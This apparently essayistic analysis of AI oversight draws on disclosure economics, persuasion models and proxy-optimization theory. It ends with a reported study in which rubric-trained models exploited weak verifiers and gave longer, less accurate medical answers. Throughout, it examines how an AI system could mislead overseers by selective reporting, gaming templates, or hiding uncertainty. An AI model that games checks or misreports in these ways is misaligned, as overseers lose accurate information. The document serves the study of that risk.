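A sceptical reader may not need a complete template. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of what economists now call the unravelling result. The result concerns a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it. The seller can keep quiet but can't lie. In Bertomeu's summary, the seller may report any range that contains the true quality, so "at least 6" is allowed for a product of quality 8 but not for one of quality 5.

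Suppose quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and the buyer pays whatever quality they expect. If every seller kept quiet, the buyer would expect the average, 5.5, so sellers with a 6 or better would gain by proving their quality. Once they do, the buyer can infer that the sellers who stay quiet have a quality from 1 to 5. The buyer then expects 3 from them, which gives sellers with a 4 or a 5 a reason to prove their quality too.

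| Qualities still silent | What the buyer expects from silence | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

The buyer ends up knowing every quality exactly, although no rule requires disclosure. This is a serious objection to worrying about incomplete templates. If the hospital board assumed the worst about whatever a report left out, a gap in the template would not mislead anyone, and the AI system would gain by adding the breakdown by site whether or not the template had a field for it.

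But the result needs strong assumptions that markets often don't satisfy. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of theory and evidence, Dranove and Jin (2010) list why unravelling does not lead sellers to disclose as the first of three key theoretical issues.

### Where unravelling stops

The presenter may have no evidence. In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye analysed a seller who may or may not know the quality, and who can't prove ignorance. Silence is then ambiguous, and a seller with bad news can hide among the uninformed. With qualities from 1 to 10, let $p$ be the chance that the seller has evidence, and suppose that informed sellers withhold the $k$ lowest qualities. The buyer's estimate after silence is

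$$e = \frac{5.5(1-p) + p\,(1+2+\dots+k)/10}{(1-p) + p\,k/10}$$

In equilibrium, the withheld qualities are exactly those below $e$.

| Chance that the seller has evidence | Qualities that informed sellers withhold | Buyer's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 4 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 1 and 2 | 2.9 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.4 |

The buyer's estimates in this model are correct on average. But when the chance of evidence is 50%, a seller who knows the quality is 1 can stay silent, and the buyer will estimate it at 4.6.

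The table suggests that a seller discloses more when the buyer is surer that the seller has evidence. Overseers of AI systems can use this, because logs can establish whether a system ran a particular test. But the pattern isn't universal. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) models people who pass signals on to their successors, and finds that disclosure becomes more selective as successors become more likely to observe what their predecessors disclosed. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) considers a broader class of persuasion games and finds that uncertainty about what the sender knows eliminates truth-telling as an equilibrium.

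The reader may also not know what the presenter could have reported. The unravelling argument assumes that the buyer knows quality runs from 1 to 10 and that the seller could prove it. A board that doesn't know results differed between sites won't notice that the report lacks a breakdown, so it won't draw any conclusion from the omission. A template with a field for results by site helps the board be sceptical because an empty field is visible, even if the template can't ensure a useful answer. The reader's ignorance is a bigger problem when an AI system knows far more than its overseer about possible tests, because the overseer can be sceptical only about omissions they can imagine.

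Unravelling can fail for a simpler reason when the reader has only a few options. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) cites earlier work in which this lets a sender withhold some information. Suppose a board adopts any tool with an expected quality of at least 5. If all presenters keep quiet, the expected quality is 5.5 and the board adopts every tool. A presenter whose tool is a 10 gains nothing by proving it, so the chain of disclosures never starts. The board can fix this by announcing that it will reject any tool whose quality the presenter doesn't prove. Presenters whose tools are a 5 or better will then prove it. This works only if the board keeps to its policy even when it expects the average unproven tool to be good enough.

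Readers are often too trusting for this process to finish. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the prediction in laboratory games between a sender with private information and a receiver who had to act on it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to their expectations of what receivers would do, which were right on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out. Such feedback is hard to get outside the laboratory. A hospital board might learn only years later that a tool had failed, or might never find out.

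Even a small mistake of this sort can matter. If the buyer in the ten-quality example takes silence to mean 3 when it should mean 1, sellers with a 1 or a 2 do better by keeping quiet, and the buyer overpays for both.

Scientific research is a closer parallel to AI reports than the sale of goods is. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) models a researcher who wants an evaluator to accept a treatment and can use private information to choose the subjects, decide which subjects get the treatment, or report outcomes selectively. The harm to the evaluator depends on which kind of manipulation the researcher uses. In a laboratory experiment published under the same main title, participants playing the researcher chose their samples much as the theory predicted, but those playing the evaluator departed from it significantly. The researchers always benefited from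 being able to manipulate the sample.

Unravelling can fail in other ways too. Bertomeu finds that disclosure costs and missing evidence are neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent it, and treats them as special cases of more general principles. All of these models also assume that the presenter can't lie, so an overseer who relies on scepticism still has to check that the disclosures are true.

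### Limiting discretion when space is short

Unravelling also requires room in the report for everything the reader might be sceptical about. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) studies senders who can reveal only one of two attributes, perhaps because the reader's attention is limited. Every sender has to leave something out, so silence about the other attribute doesn't lead to complete unravelling. The practical question is then who should choose what goes into the report.

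In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) studied a party that can verifiably disclose some, but not all, of its private information. They showed that, under certain circumstances, rules limiting the party's discretion make its disclosures more informative and so improve decisions. *Selected Facts* describes one of their models, in which the sender has several two-valued signals and can reveal only one.

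A small calculation shows how such a rule can help. Suppose that half of all screening tools are useful. At any given site, a useful tool has an 80% chance of improving results and a useless one has a 40% chance, independently of the other sites. There are four sites, and the report has room for one. If the AI system chooses the site, it will report an improvement whenever at least one site has one, which happens for 99.8% of useful tools and 87% of useless ones. A reported improvement then raises the probability that the tool is useful from 50% to only 53%. If the board instead names a site after the trial, an improvement there raises the probability to 67%, and a lack of improvement lowers it to 25%.

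| What the board sees | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| One site that the system chooses | 56% |
| One site that the board names after the trial | 70% |
| All four sites | 82% |

These figures assume that the board treats an improvement the same way whichever site it comes from, and that wrongly adopting a tool is as bad as wrongly rejecting one. The template that names a site is plainly incomplete, since it leaves out three quarters of the trial. With it, the board still gets three decisions in ten wrong, but that is a clear improvement on letting the system choose.

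Chen, Lewis and colleagues (2014), in *The Social Value of Accounting Standards*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, firms know how reliable their own information is, but the people who use it do not. Without a standard, a firm with reliable information can prove its reliability only by limiting how widely it publishes, at a loss to itself. A common standard removes the need to do this, although users then treat every firm's information as having average reliability. The model has no conflicts of interest, so it is a limited guide to presenters who want approval. It still adds a reason to think that restrictions can be worth having, and Chen and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on enforcement.

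Letting the AI system choose what to report can sometimes help the reader, though. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) analyse a listener who must decide on a request that depends on two aspects, but who can check at most one. Suppose a tool scores between 0 and 1 on each of two aspects, with every score equally likely, and deserves adoption if the scores add up to at least 1. A board that checks an aspect at random and approves any score of at least 1/2 will be wrong a quarter of the time. If the board instead lets the AI system choose the aspect but requires at least 2/3, it will be wrong only a sixth of the time. Hoffmann and colleagues find something similar for a broad set of common distributions. A wary reader can learn more from the better of two attributes than from one picked at random, because the reader then knows that the other can be no better.

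This example differs from the four-site one largely because the field holds a score instead of a pass-or-fail result. Nearly every tool can show an improvement at one site out of four, so a pass-or-fail result picked by the system carries little information. A score picked by the system still separates good tools from bad ones, as long as the board raises its approval threshold to allow for the selection. If a trusting board keeps the threshold at 1/2, it will be wrong a quarter of the time, just as it would be with a random check, but all of its errors will be approvals of tools it should have rejected.

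## What models of optimization say about finding the gaps

Counting records and reports can show that a template has a gap, but not how hard the gap is to find. Several formal models address the search, and in one of them the overseer's published rules help the liar. *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces this model with a story about a visitor to a full bar in Tel Aviv. The hostess explained that she would now admit only people who were meeting a friend inside. The visitor would not otherwise have known which lie to tell, and claimed to be meeting a friend.

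### Rules that lead to a passing answer

In the model, a listener announces a codex, a set of if-then rules for the speaker's answers. The listener commits to accepting anyone whose answers satisfy every rule, and cannot check the answers. The speaker wants to be accepted whatever the truth is. A codex is therefore much like a reporting template whose entries nobody verifies.

Suppose a search committee wants to hire people with consistent preferences. It asks each candidate to compare three plans, a, b and c, two at a time. A consistent candidate can rank the plans, while an inconsistent one goes round in a circle, preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. The committee announces four rules:

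1. If you prefer a to b and b to c, you must prefer a to c.
2. If you prefer b to a and c to b, you must prefer c to a.
3. If you prefer a to b and a to c, you must prefer c to b.
4. If you prefer c to a and c to b, you must prefer a to b.

Rules 1 and 2 exclude the circles. Rules 3 and 4 exclude the two rankings with b in the middle, which looks perverse because the committee has nothing against people who hold those rankings. The codex works because Glazer and Rubinstein assume people lie in a particular way. A speaker starts from the true answers. If they break a rule, the speaker changes the one answer that the rule says "must" be different and checks whether the new set passes. If it doesn't, the speaker returns to the true answers and tries another rule that they break.

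| Candidate | True preferences | Rule broken | Answers after the change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | a, then c, then b | None | No change | Passes honestly |
| Bob | a, then b, then c | 3 | a, then c, then b | Passes by lying |
| Carol | a over b, b over c, c over a | 1 | a, then b, then c | Fails, because these answers break rule 3 |

The committee gets the result it wanted, since Alice and Bob are consistent and pass, while Carol is inconsistent and fails. But Carol fails only because she gives up after one correction. If she started again from her new answers, rule 3 would lead her to the same lie as Bob, and she would pass. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that a fully rational speaker can always find a passing set of answers, regardless of the truth. Here, four of the eight possible sets pass.

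Glazer and Rubinstein also analyse speakers who keep correcting their answers. A codex can still reject them if it traps them in what the paper calls a "circle of lies", in which each correction leads to another set of answers that fails, and eventually back to one the speaker has already tried. This committee can't build such a trap, because the only candidates it wants to reject have circular preferences, and changing any single answer turns circular preferences into a consistent ranking. Their results imply that no codex of this kind would separate the consistent candidates from inconsistent ones who keep revising. An AI system that redrafts a report until a judge model passes it behaves like the persistent version of Carol.

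The paper includes experiments with people from more than 30 countries who had taken a course in game theory. Participants first answered three questions about themselves, such as whether they usually went to bed before midnight. They then saw six rules and answered again, supposing that they badly wanted to enter a prize draw and that the organisers couldn't check their answers. Only two of the eight possible sets of answers satisfied all the rules. Among people whose honest answers passed, 80% gave passing answers the second time, compared with 54% of those who could reach a passing set in one step by following a rule and 36% of everyone else.

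The codex favoured the people it was meant to favour, but 36% is still above the 25% that random guessing would achieve. The successful liars in that last group took a median of 317 seconds, compared with 125 seconds for successful participants who could pass honestly. The work of searching was largely what held people back, but a computer can try all eight sets of answers in an instant.

A much larger codex might hinder computers too. Deciding whether any answers satisfy an arbitrary set of logical rules is an NP-complete problem, which probably means that no method is fast in every case. An honest speaker doesn't have to solve this problem, so the complexity would in principle hinder only liars. But reporting templates are much simpler than that, and published reports provide many examples that pass.

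### The strength of a questionnaire

Glazer and Rubinstein (2014), in *Complex Questionnaires*, treat the ability to game a set of questions as a matter of degree. The dishonest agent doesn't know which sets of answers the questioner accepts but can detect regularities among them. An agent of rank $d$ detects every regularity in which the answers to at most $d$ questions determine the answer to another. At rank 0, the agent notices only when everyone who passed gave the same answer to a question. At rank 1, the agent also notices patterns such as "everyone who said no to this question said yes to that one".

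The agent then abandons the truth and picks at random from the responses that fit every regularity detected. If $\Theta$ is the set of accepted responses and $\Theta_d$ is the set of responses that fit, the probability of success is

$$\alpha_d = \frac{|\Theta|}{|\Theta_d|}$$

Suppose someone wants to identify scholars interested in at least two of three fields: law, economics and history. The obvious questionnaire has one question for each field. Of the eight possible responses, the four with two or three yeses are acceptable. An agent of rank 0 detects nothing, because no question has the same answer in all four. It therefore succeeds with probability 4/8. An agent of rank 1 notices that, among these responses, a no to one field always comes with a yes to the other two. Only the four acceptable responses fit that pattern, so this agent always succeeds.

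Now suppose the questions ask whether a scholar knows each of three books: Richard Posner's *Sex and Reason* (law and economics), Lawrence Friedman's *The Book Club Murder* (law and history), and Robert Fogel's *Which Road to the Past?* (economics and history). Glazer and Rubinstein assume that scholars know a book if and only if they are interested in both of its fields. A scholar interested in two of the fields therefore knows one book, a scholar interested in all three knows every book, and anyone else knows none. The acceptable responses are three yeses or exactly one. A single answer no longer determines any other, so an agent of rank 1 again has a 4/8 chance of success. An agent of rank 2 notices that any two answers in an acceptable response determine the third, and always succeeds.

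| Rank of the dishonest agent | Success with direct questions | Success with questions about books |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

When everyone is honest, the two questionnaires select the same scholars. The books are an improvement only against agents of rank 1. A template's strength therefore depends on the presenter's ability, and one that has worked well may fail with a more capable presenter.

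The questioner can do better than three books by asking seven suitably chosen questions, against which an agent of rank 1 succeeds only a third of the time. But if there are $n$ acceptable profiles (here four), an agent of rank $n-1$ can pass any questionnaire. Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that for any fixed rank, the chance of cheating successfully on the best questionnaire approaches zero as $n$ grows. The number of questions in the proof's questionnaires grows exponentially with $n$, and the result can fail if the agent's rank rises with $n$ too. So an overseer can use a very long form to stay ahead of a presenter whose ability is fixed.

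A longer questionnaire isn't always harder to cheat on. Suppose there are four acceptable profiles, a, b, c and d, and three questions, "Are you a or b?", "Are you c?" and "Are you d?" Three responses are acceptable, each with a single yes. An agent of rank 1 can rule out everything except those three and the response with no yeses, so it cheats successfully with probability 3/4. Adding the question "Are you a?" splits one acceptable response into two. Now four of the five responses the agent can't rule out are acceptable, and its chance of success rises to 4/5.

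The model makes the questioner's task easier by assuming that the agent can't copy an accepted response or work out from the questions what the questioner is after. Glazer and Rubinstein concede that an agent who could reason backwards from the questions would probably pass. A language model is likely to know that Posner wrote about law and economics, and anyone can read CONSORT and the thousands of trial reports that follow it. Hiding the criteria would leave the presenter less informed, but a reporting template usually has to be public so that honest presenters can follow it.

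### When the overseer verifies the entries

Bob and the dishonest scholar both succeed by giving false answers, which a template can rule out if someone checks them. Glazer and Rubinstein name verification as a separate tool and note that it is often too expensive or insufficient. Where it is available, rank no longer affects whether this kind of cheating succeeds. A scholar who falsely claims to know *Sex and Reason* will fail a conversation about it, however clever the choice of claim. Direct questions would then work as well as questions about books.

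Partial verification can even reverse the ranking of the two questionnaires, making the one that is harder to guess easier to lie on. Suppose the questioner checks one answer out of three at random. A scholar with none of the three interests has to falsify two answers to the direct questions, so the questioner catches the lie two times in three. The same scholar has to falsify only one answer about the books, so the questioner catches the lie one time in three.

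A capable presenter who can't falsify entries can still use the discretion the template leaves. Let $T(R)$ be the set of compliant reports with true entries for the record $R$, and let $p(r)$ be the probability that the overseer approves the tool after reading report $r$. The presenter looks for the report in $T(R)$ with the highest $p(r)$. If the record doesn't support approval, that report is likely to be misleading, unless the overseer's standards are low enough to accept the record's shortcomings or every report in $T(R)$ makes them plain. An overseer with the scepticism that drives unravelling would be less likely to approve the tool after reading a report that leaves things out.

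The chance of finding a gap depends on its size and on how hard the presenter searches. Suppose that one in every 100 true and compliant drafts about a poor tool would win approval. A presenter who writes a single draft at random has a 1% chance of producing one. With 100 independent drafts, the presenter has a 63% chance of having at least one to submit, and with 500 the chance is over 99%. If only one draft in a trillion would win approval, a million random drafts would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of including one. Proving that the template has a gap doesn't show how rare such drafts are.

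Real search is not random, because a system that understands its readers can go straight to "missed cases fell by 25%" without trying hundreds of alternatives. But to choose well, it must be able to predict which drafts the overseer will approve, using either feedback or a good model of the overseer. Without that ability, it could write the most effective misleading report and fail to recognise it.

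### Optimizing only part of what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how bad things get when a system optimizes an objective that leaves out something people value. In its model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, and people's utility $U$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \leq 0$, where the cost function $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. A person gives the system a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to increase the proxy as much as possible.

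By their Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state couldn't have been final.

Driving an omitted attribute to its floor need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which utility is certain to collapse. The main condition, compactness, means roughly that for any level of utility, moving far enough from the present state in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. If compactness holds and the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell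 also prove the converse, so this guarantee holds only if compactness does.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes, namely advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure. The following numbers are illustrative, with floors at zero and a starting point high in diversity and well-being:

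| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

As the system optimizes the proxy, utility first climbs from 16 to 20, the highest value possible, and then falls. The loss is largest relative to the proxy's gain in the last stretch, where utility drops by 1.86 while the proxy rises by 0.14. A designer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout.

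*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a different model, in which a designer can convey only limited information about what people want. The agent pursues a fixed objective that judges outcomes, not the actions that led to them. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and also produces something valuable. This suggests that some pressure to win approval may improve a report, for instance by making it clearer, but far more pressure may spoil it. The parallel is loose because the paper's agent acts directly on the world, while a presenter acts through the decision of an overseer who can say no.

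The collapse in Theorem 2 is also less general than it may appear. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, stresses the role of the floors. In one of his examples, people care equally about two features, the world starts with 2 units of each, and a system maximizes only the first. It ends with about 4.25 units of the first and none of the second, which is slightly better than the start, because the floor keeps the second from falling any further. Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can do harm even when utility has one.

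A hospital board can lose only so much by adopting a poor screening tool, so the theorem's unlimited losses don't carry over. A template with verified entries can limit the damage further by raising the minimum amount of information the board receives. A required count of false alarms, for instance, ensures that the board learns something about harms, even if the system would otherwise report nothing about them. The damage that remains possible depends on how high the template sets these minimums.

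Adding the missing attributes to the objective doesn't remove the danger entirely. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider systems that care about every attribute people care about but trade them off differently. Their example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on each. With the wrong trade-off, it could buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to very dissatisfied customers. This kind of outcome can occur whenever there is a bad state in which no attribute can rise without another falling.

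A template might likewise have a field for everything that matters and still reward the wrong balance among its fields. But Cross and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that harmful objectives of this kind exist, not how often training would produce one. A proof that a template is incomplete leaves the same question open.

### Updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study ways to avoid the collapse. If the system can keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy reflects how people value the remaining attributes, any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. It is difficult, however, to get a system to leave many attributes unchanged when nobody has listed them.

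Alternatively, a person can check the state of the world at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the system off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the system might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny improvement in a scored one, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. These checks are more useful if the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the scored ones.

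With an efficient system, the person should score the attributes with the highest sensitivity, defined for attribute $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

This is the extra utility that comes from spending a little more on that attribute. Near the current state, any improvement in such a proxy also improves utility, so a series of short steps with updated proxies can bring steady gains. The result assumes that utility is concave and cost is convex, which roughly means that each extra unit of an attribute adds no more benefit than the one before it and costs no less. The system must also change the world slowly relative to how often the proxy is updated.

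In the recommendation example, sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$, so it is highest for the scarcest attribute. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, which makes the designers' original proxy a good choice. Once all four attributes reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and no further gain is possible. A designer who stops there keeps a utility of 20, the best possible result, while letting the system continue to optimize the same proxy ends in a loss.

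This is a serious point in favour of templates that overseers revise as they go. But the person in the model sees the full state of the world at every update, including the attributes the proxy omits, and knows how much each one matters. An overseer who depends on the report can't see what it omits. In the case of the two hospitals, a board that reads only "120 false alarms" has no reason to add a field for follow-up procedures. Revising the template works to the extent that the overseer can see the record some other way.

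### Effort moves to whatever the score covers

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies an idea from economics to AI systems. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who have several tasks, some easier for an employer to measure than others. As Wang and Huang summarise the result, workers shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. A school that pays its teachers for test results should therefore expect them to spend less time on whatever the tests leave out.

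In Wang and Huang's version, an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among $N$ dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each. The designer values dimension $i$ with weight $w_i$, but the evaluation scores only $K$ of the dimensions, where $K$ is less than $N$, and gives each scored one a reward weight $r_i$. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 represents how far the score drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's real aims. The system then behaves as if it valued the dimensions with these weights:

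$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if dimension } i \text{ is scored} \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

Their Proposition 1 shows that the system never puts more effort into an unscored dimension than is best for the designer, and in standard cases it puts in less. The overall allocation of effort always differs from the best one, and the designer always loses some value.

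Suppose a report has two dimensions that the board values equally, the accuracy of the required figures and the clarity with which it explains the uncertainty. The template scores only the figures, with a reward weight of 1. Quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, so the system divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights. If half its motivation comes from the score and half from the report's value to the board, the weights are 1 and 0.5, so effort splits in the ratio 1 to 0.25, or 80/20. The report's value is then $\sqrt{0.8} + \sqrt{0.2} \approx 1.34$, about 5% less than the $2\sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.41$ from an equal split.

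| Share of motivation from the score | Weights (figures, uncertainty) | Split of effort | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 50/50 | 0% |
| Half | 1, 0.5 | 80/20 | 5% |
| Nine tenths | 1, 0.1 | 99/1 | 23% |
| All | 1, 0 | 100/0 | 29% |

Effort becomes heavily distorted well before much value is lost, because the first few units of effort on the neglected dimension do the most good and the system still supplies some of them. Even if the system optimizes only for the score, the board loses only 29% of the value, since accurate figures are still useful. Wang and Huang add that the distortion shrinks when the dimensions are correlated. For example, a system that checks its false-alarm figures carefully may also notice the differences between sites.

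They also argue that the problem grows as AI agents gain tools. Every tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does every pair of tools that interact. With 10 tools that all interact, there are at least 55 dimensions, and with 100 there are at least 5,050. If evaluators can assess three dimensions per tool, the share they cover falls from 55% to 6%. But this count treats every dimension alike, and a board may not care about most of the 5,050.

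Wang and Huang assume that evaluations are incomplete, so their proposition gives no independent support to the claim that templates are. One of their axioms is that the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has, and they hold that this is true of every possible evaluation system. The vaccine fridge is a counterexample to that claim. They do acknowledge that their result fails where the evaluation covers every dimension, and mention formal verification as a possible case.

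Counting dimensions can also be misleading, because a score's effect depends on whether it responds to each thing the board cares about, in the right proportion. Wang and Huang argue that a judge who gives one overall score makes the problem worse by providing only one dimension of feedback. But in the two-dimension case, a single score equal to the sum of the two qualities would lead the system to split its effort 50/50, as the board wants. A single rating from a judge who reads well could do better than a long checklist that omits something important.

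### Neglecting a fact and hiding it

A larger difficulty in applying these models to reports is that a report can neglect a dimension without misleading anyone about it. In the 99/1 case, the report barely explains its uncertainty, which may leave the board uninformed without giving it a false belief. Neither Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell nor Wang and Huang model a reader with beliefs, so the losses in their models are reductions in quality rather than errors in a reader's beliefs.

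Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, it becomes worthwhile for a system to spend part of its effort making its output harder to evaluate. They offer a partial analysis but say they have not proved the conjecture.

A small change to their formula shows when a system would gain from hiding something. They require every reward weight to be positive. Suppose instead that the reward is the board's approval, and that a clear explanation of the uncertainty makes approval less likely. The uncertainty dimension then has a reward weight of, say, −1, and its total weight is

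$$\lambda(-1) + (1-\lambda)(1) = 1 - 2\lambda$$

When less than half of the system's motivation comes from approval, the system still benefits from explaining the uncertainty and puts some effort into it. At exactly half, the system is indifferent. Above half, it benefits from making the uncertainty harder to see, and would spend effort on that if the template allowed it.

The sign of the reward weight depends on the overseer. If the hospital board distrusts any report without a confidence interval, the system gains by including one and explaining it well. But if a wide interval would scare the board into rejecting the tool, the system gains by putting the interval in the required field and drawing attention to something else.

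## What AI systems do when judged against a fixed list of criteria

The formal models predict that a system optimized for a score will neglect whatever the score leaves out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using language models they trained to satisfy rubrics. Reward hacking means raising a score while moving away from the quality the score is supposed to measure.

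A poor answer can get a high rubric score because the checker wrongly credits it with meeting a criterion, or because the rubric leaves out something important. A better checker would solve the first problem but not the second. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to measure the two separately.

### Training against a rubric

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to answer medical questions in some runs and science questions in others. Each question had its own rubric, and another model, the verifier, decided whether the answer met each criterion. The reward extends the weighted score that Gunjal and colleagues used to criteria with negative weights, with $g_k$ for the verifier's yes (1) or no (0) on each criterion:

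$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The second sum allows for criteria that describe something bad, such as "recommends a dangerous dose", and an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault. But every weight in these datasets was positive, so a rubric could discourage errors only through criteria such as "contains no medically incorrect statements".

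A fixed rubric can score an answer with false statements above an accurate one. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine particular facts an answer includes, and a tenth point if the answer contains no false statements. A short, accurate answer with four of the facts scores 5 out of 10. A longer answer with seven of the facts and two false statements scores 7. A third false statement would not lower its score, because it has already lost the only point for accuracy.

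The four main runs differed only in subject and verifier. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers checked both verifiers against a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that were not used in the training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92% of the criteria in both subjects.

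Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had begun to credit since the last check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Subject | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
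| Strong | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, most of the model's apparent new successes were therefore the verifier's mistakes. This was not visible in the verifier's own scores, which kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. With the weak verifier, the medical model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, it ended at 0.316. Versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave better answers by the panel's standards, but the share of rejected credits rose by about the same 25 percentage points.

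When the verifiers made mistakes, they typically accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or gave credit for mentioning the right topic when the criterion required a particular statement. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. These are failures to enforce the rubric, like the unnoticed departures from preregistered plans, because the answers didn't comply with it.

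Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This gap shrinks as training teaches the model to write as if it could see the rubric. The gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

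### When the verifier is right and the rubric is incomplete

The medical run with the strong verifier produced the more important result for templates. A panel of three models compared the trained model's answers with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when the same three models judged without it.

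Without the rubric, the judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and every other rating fell too. The content of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault criteria they met fell slightly,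 from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, such as a line about consulting a doctor, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of false claims rose. But among answers to the same question, those that met more of the presence criteria had nearly the same proportion of false claims. The trained model seems to have written more, at roughly the same error rate, because the rubric rewarded additions and penalized mistakes only lightly. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways an answer can mislead.

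The judges without the rubric still had instructions, however, and these favoured the untrained model. The judges had to rate conciseness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also had to base the rating for factual correctness on the number of errors, so a longer answer would get a lower rating than a shorter one with the same error rate. The 78.4% therefore partly reflects what the researchers asked the judges to look for, although a patient may well be worse off with more false statements.

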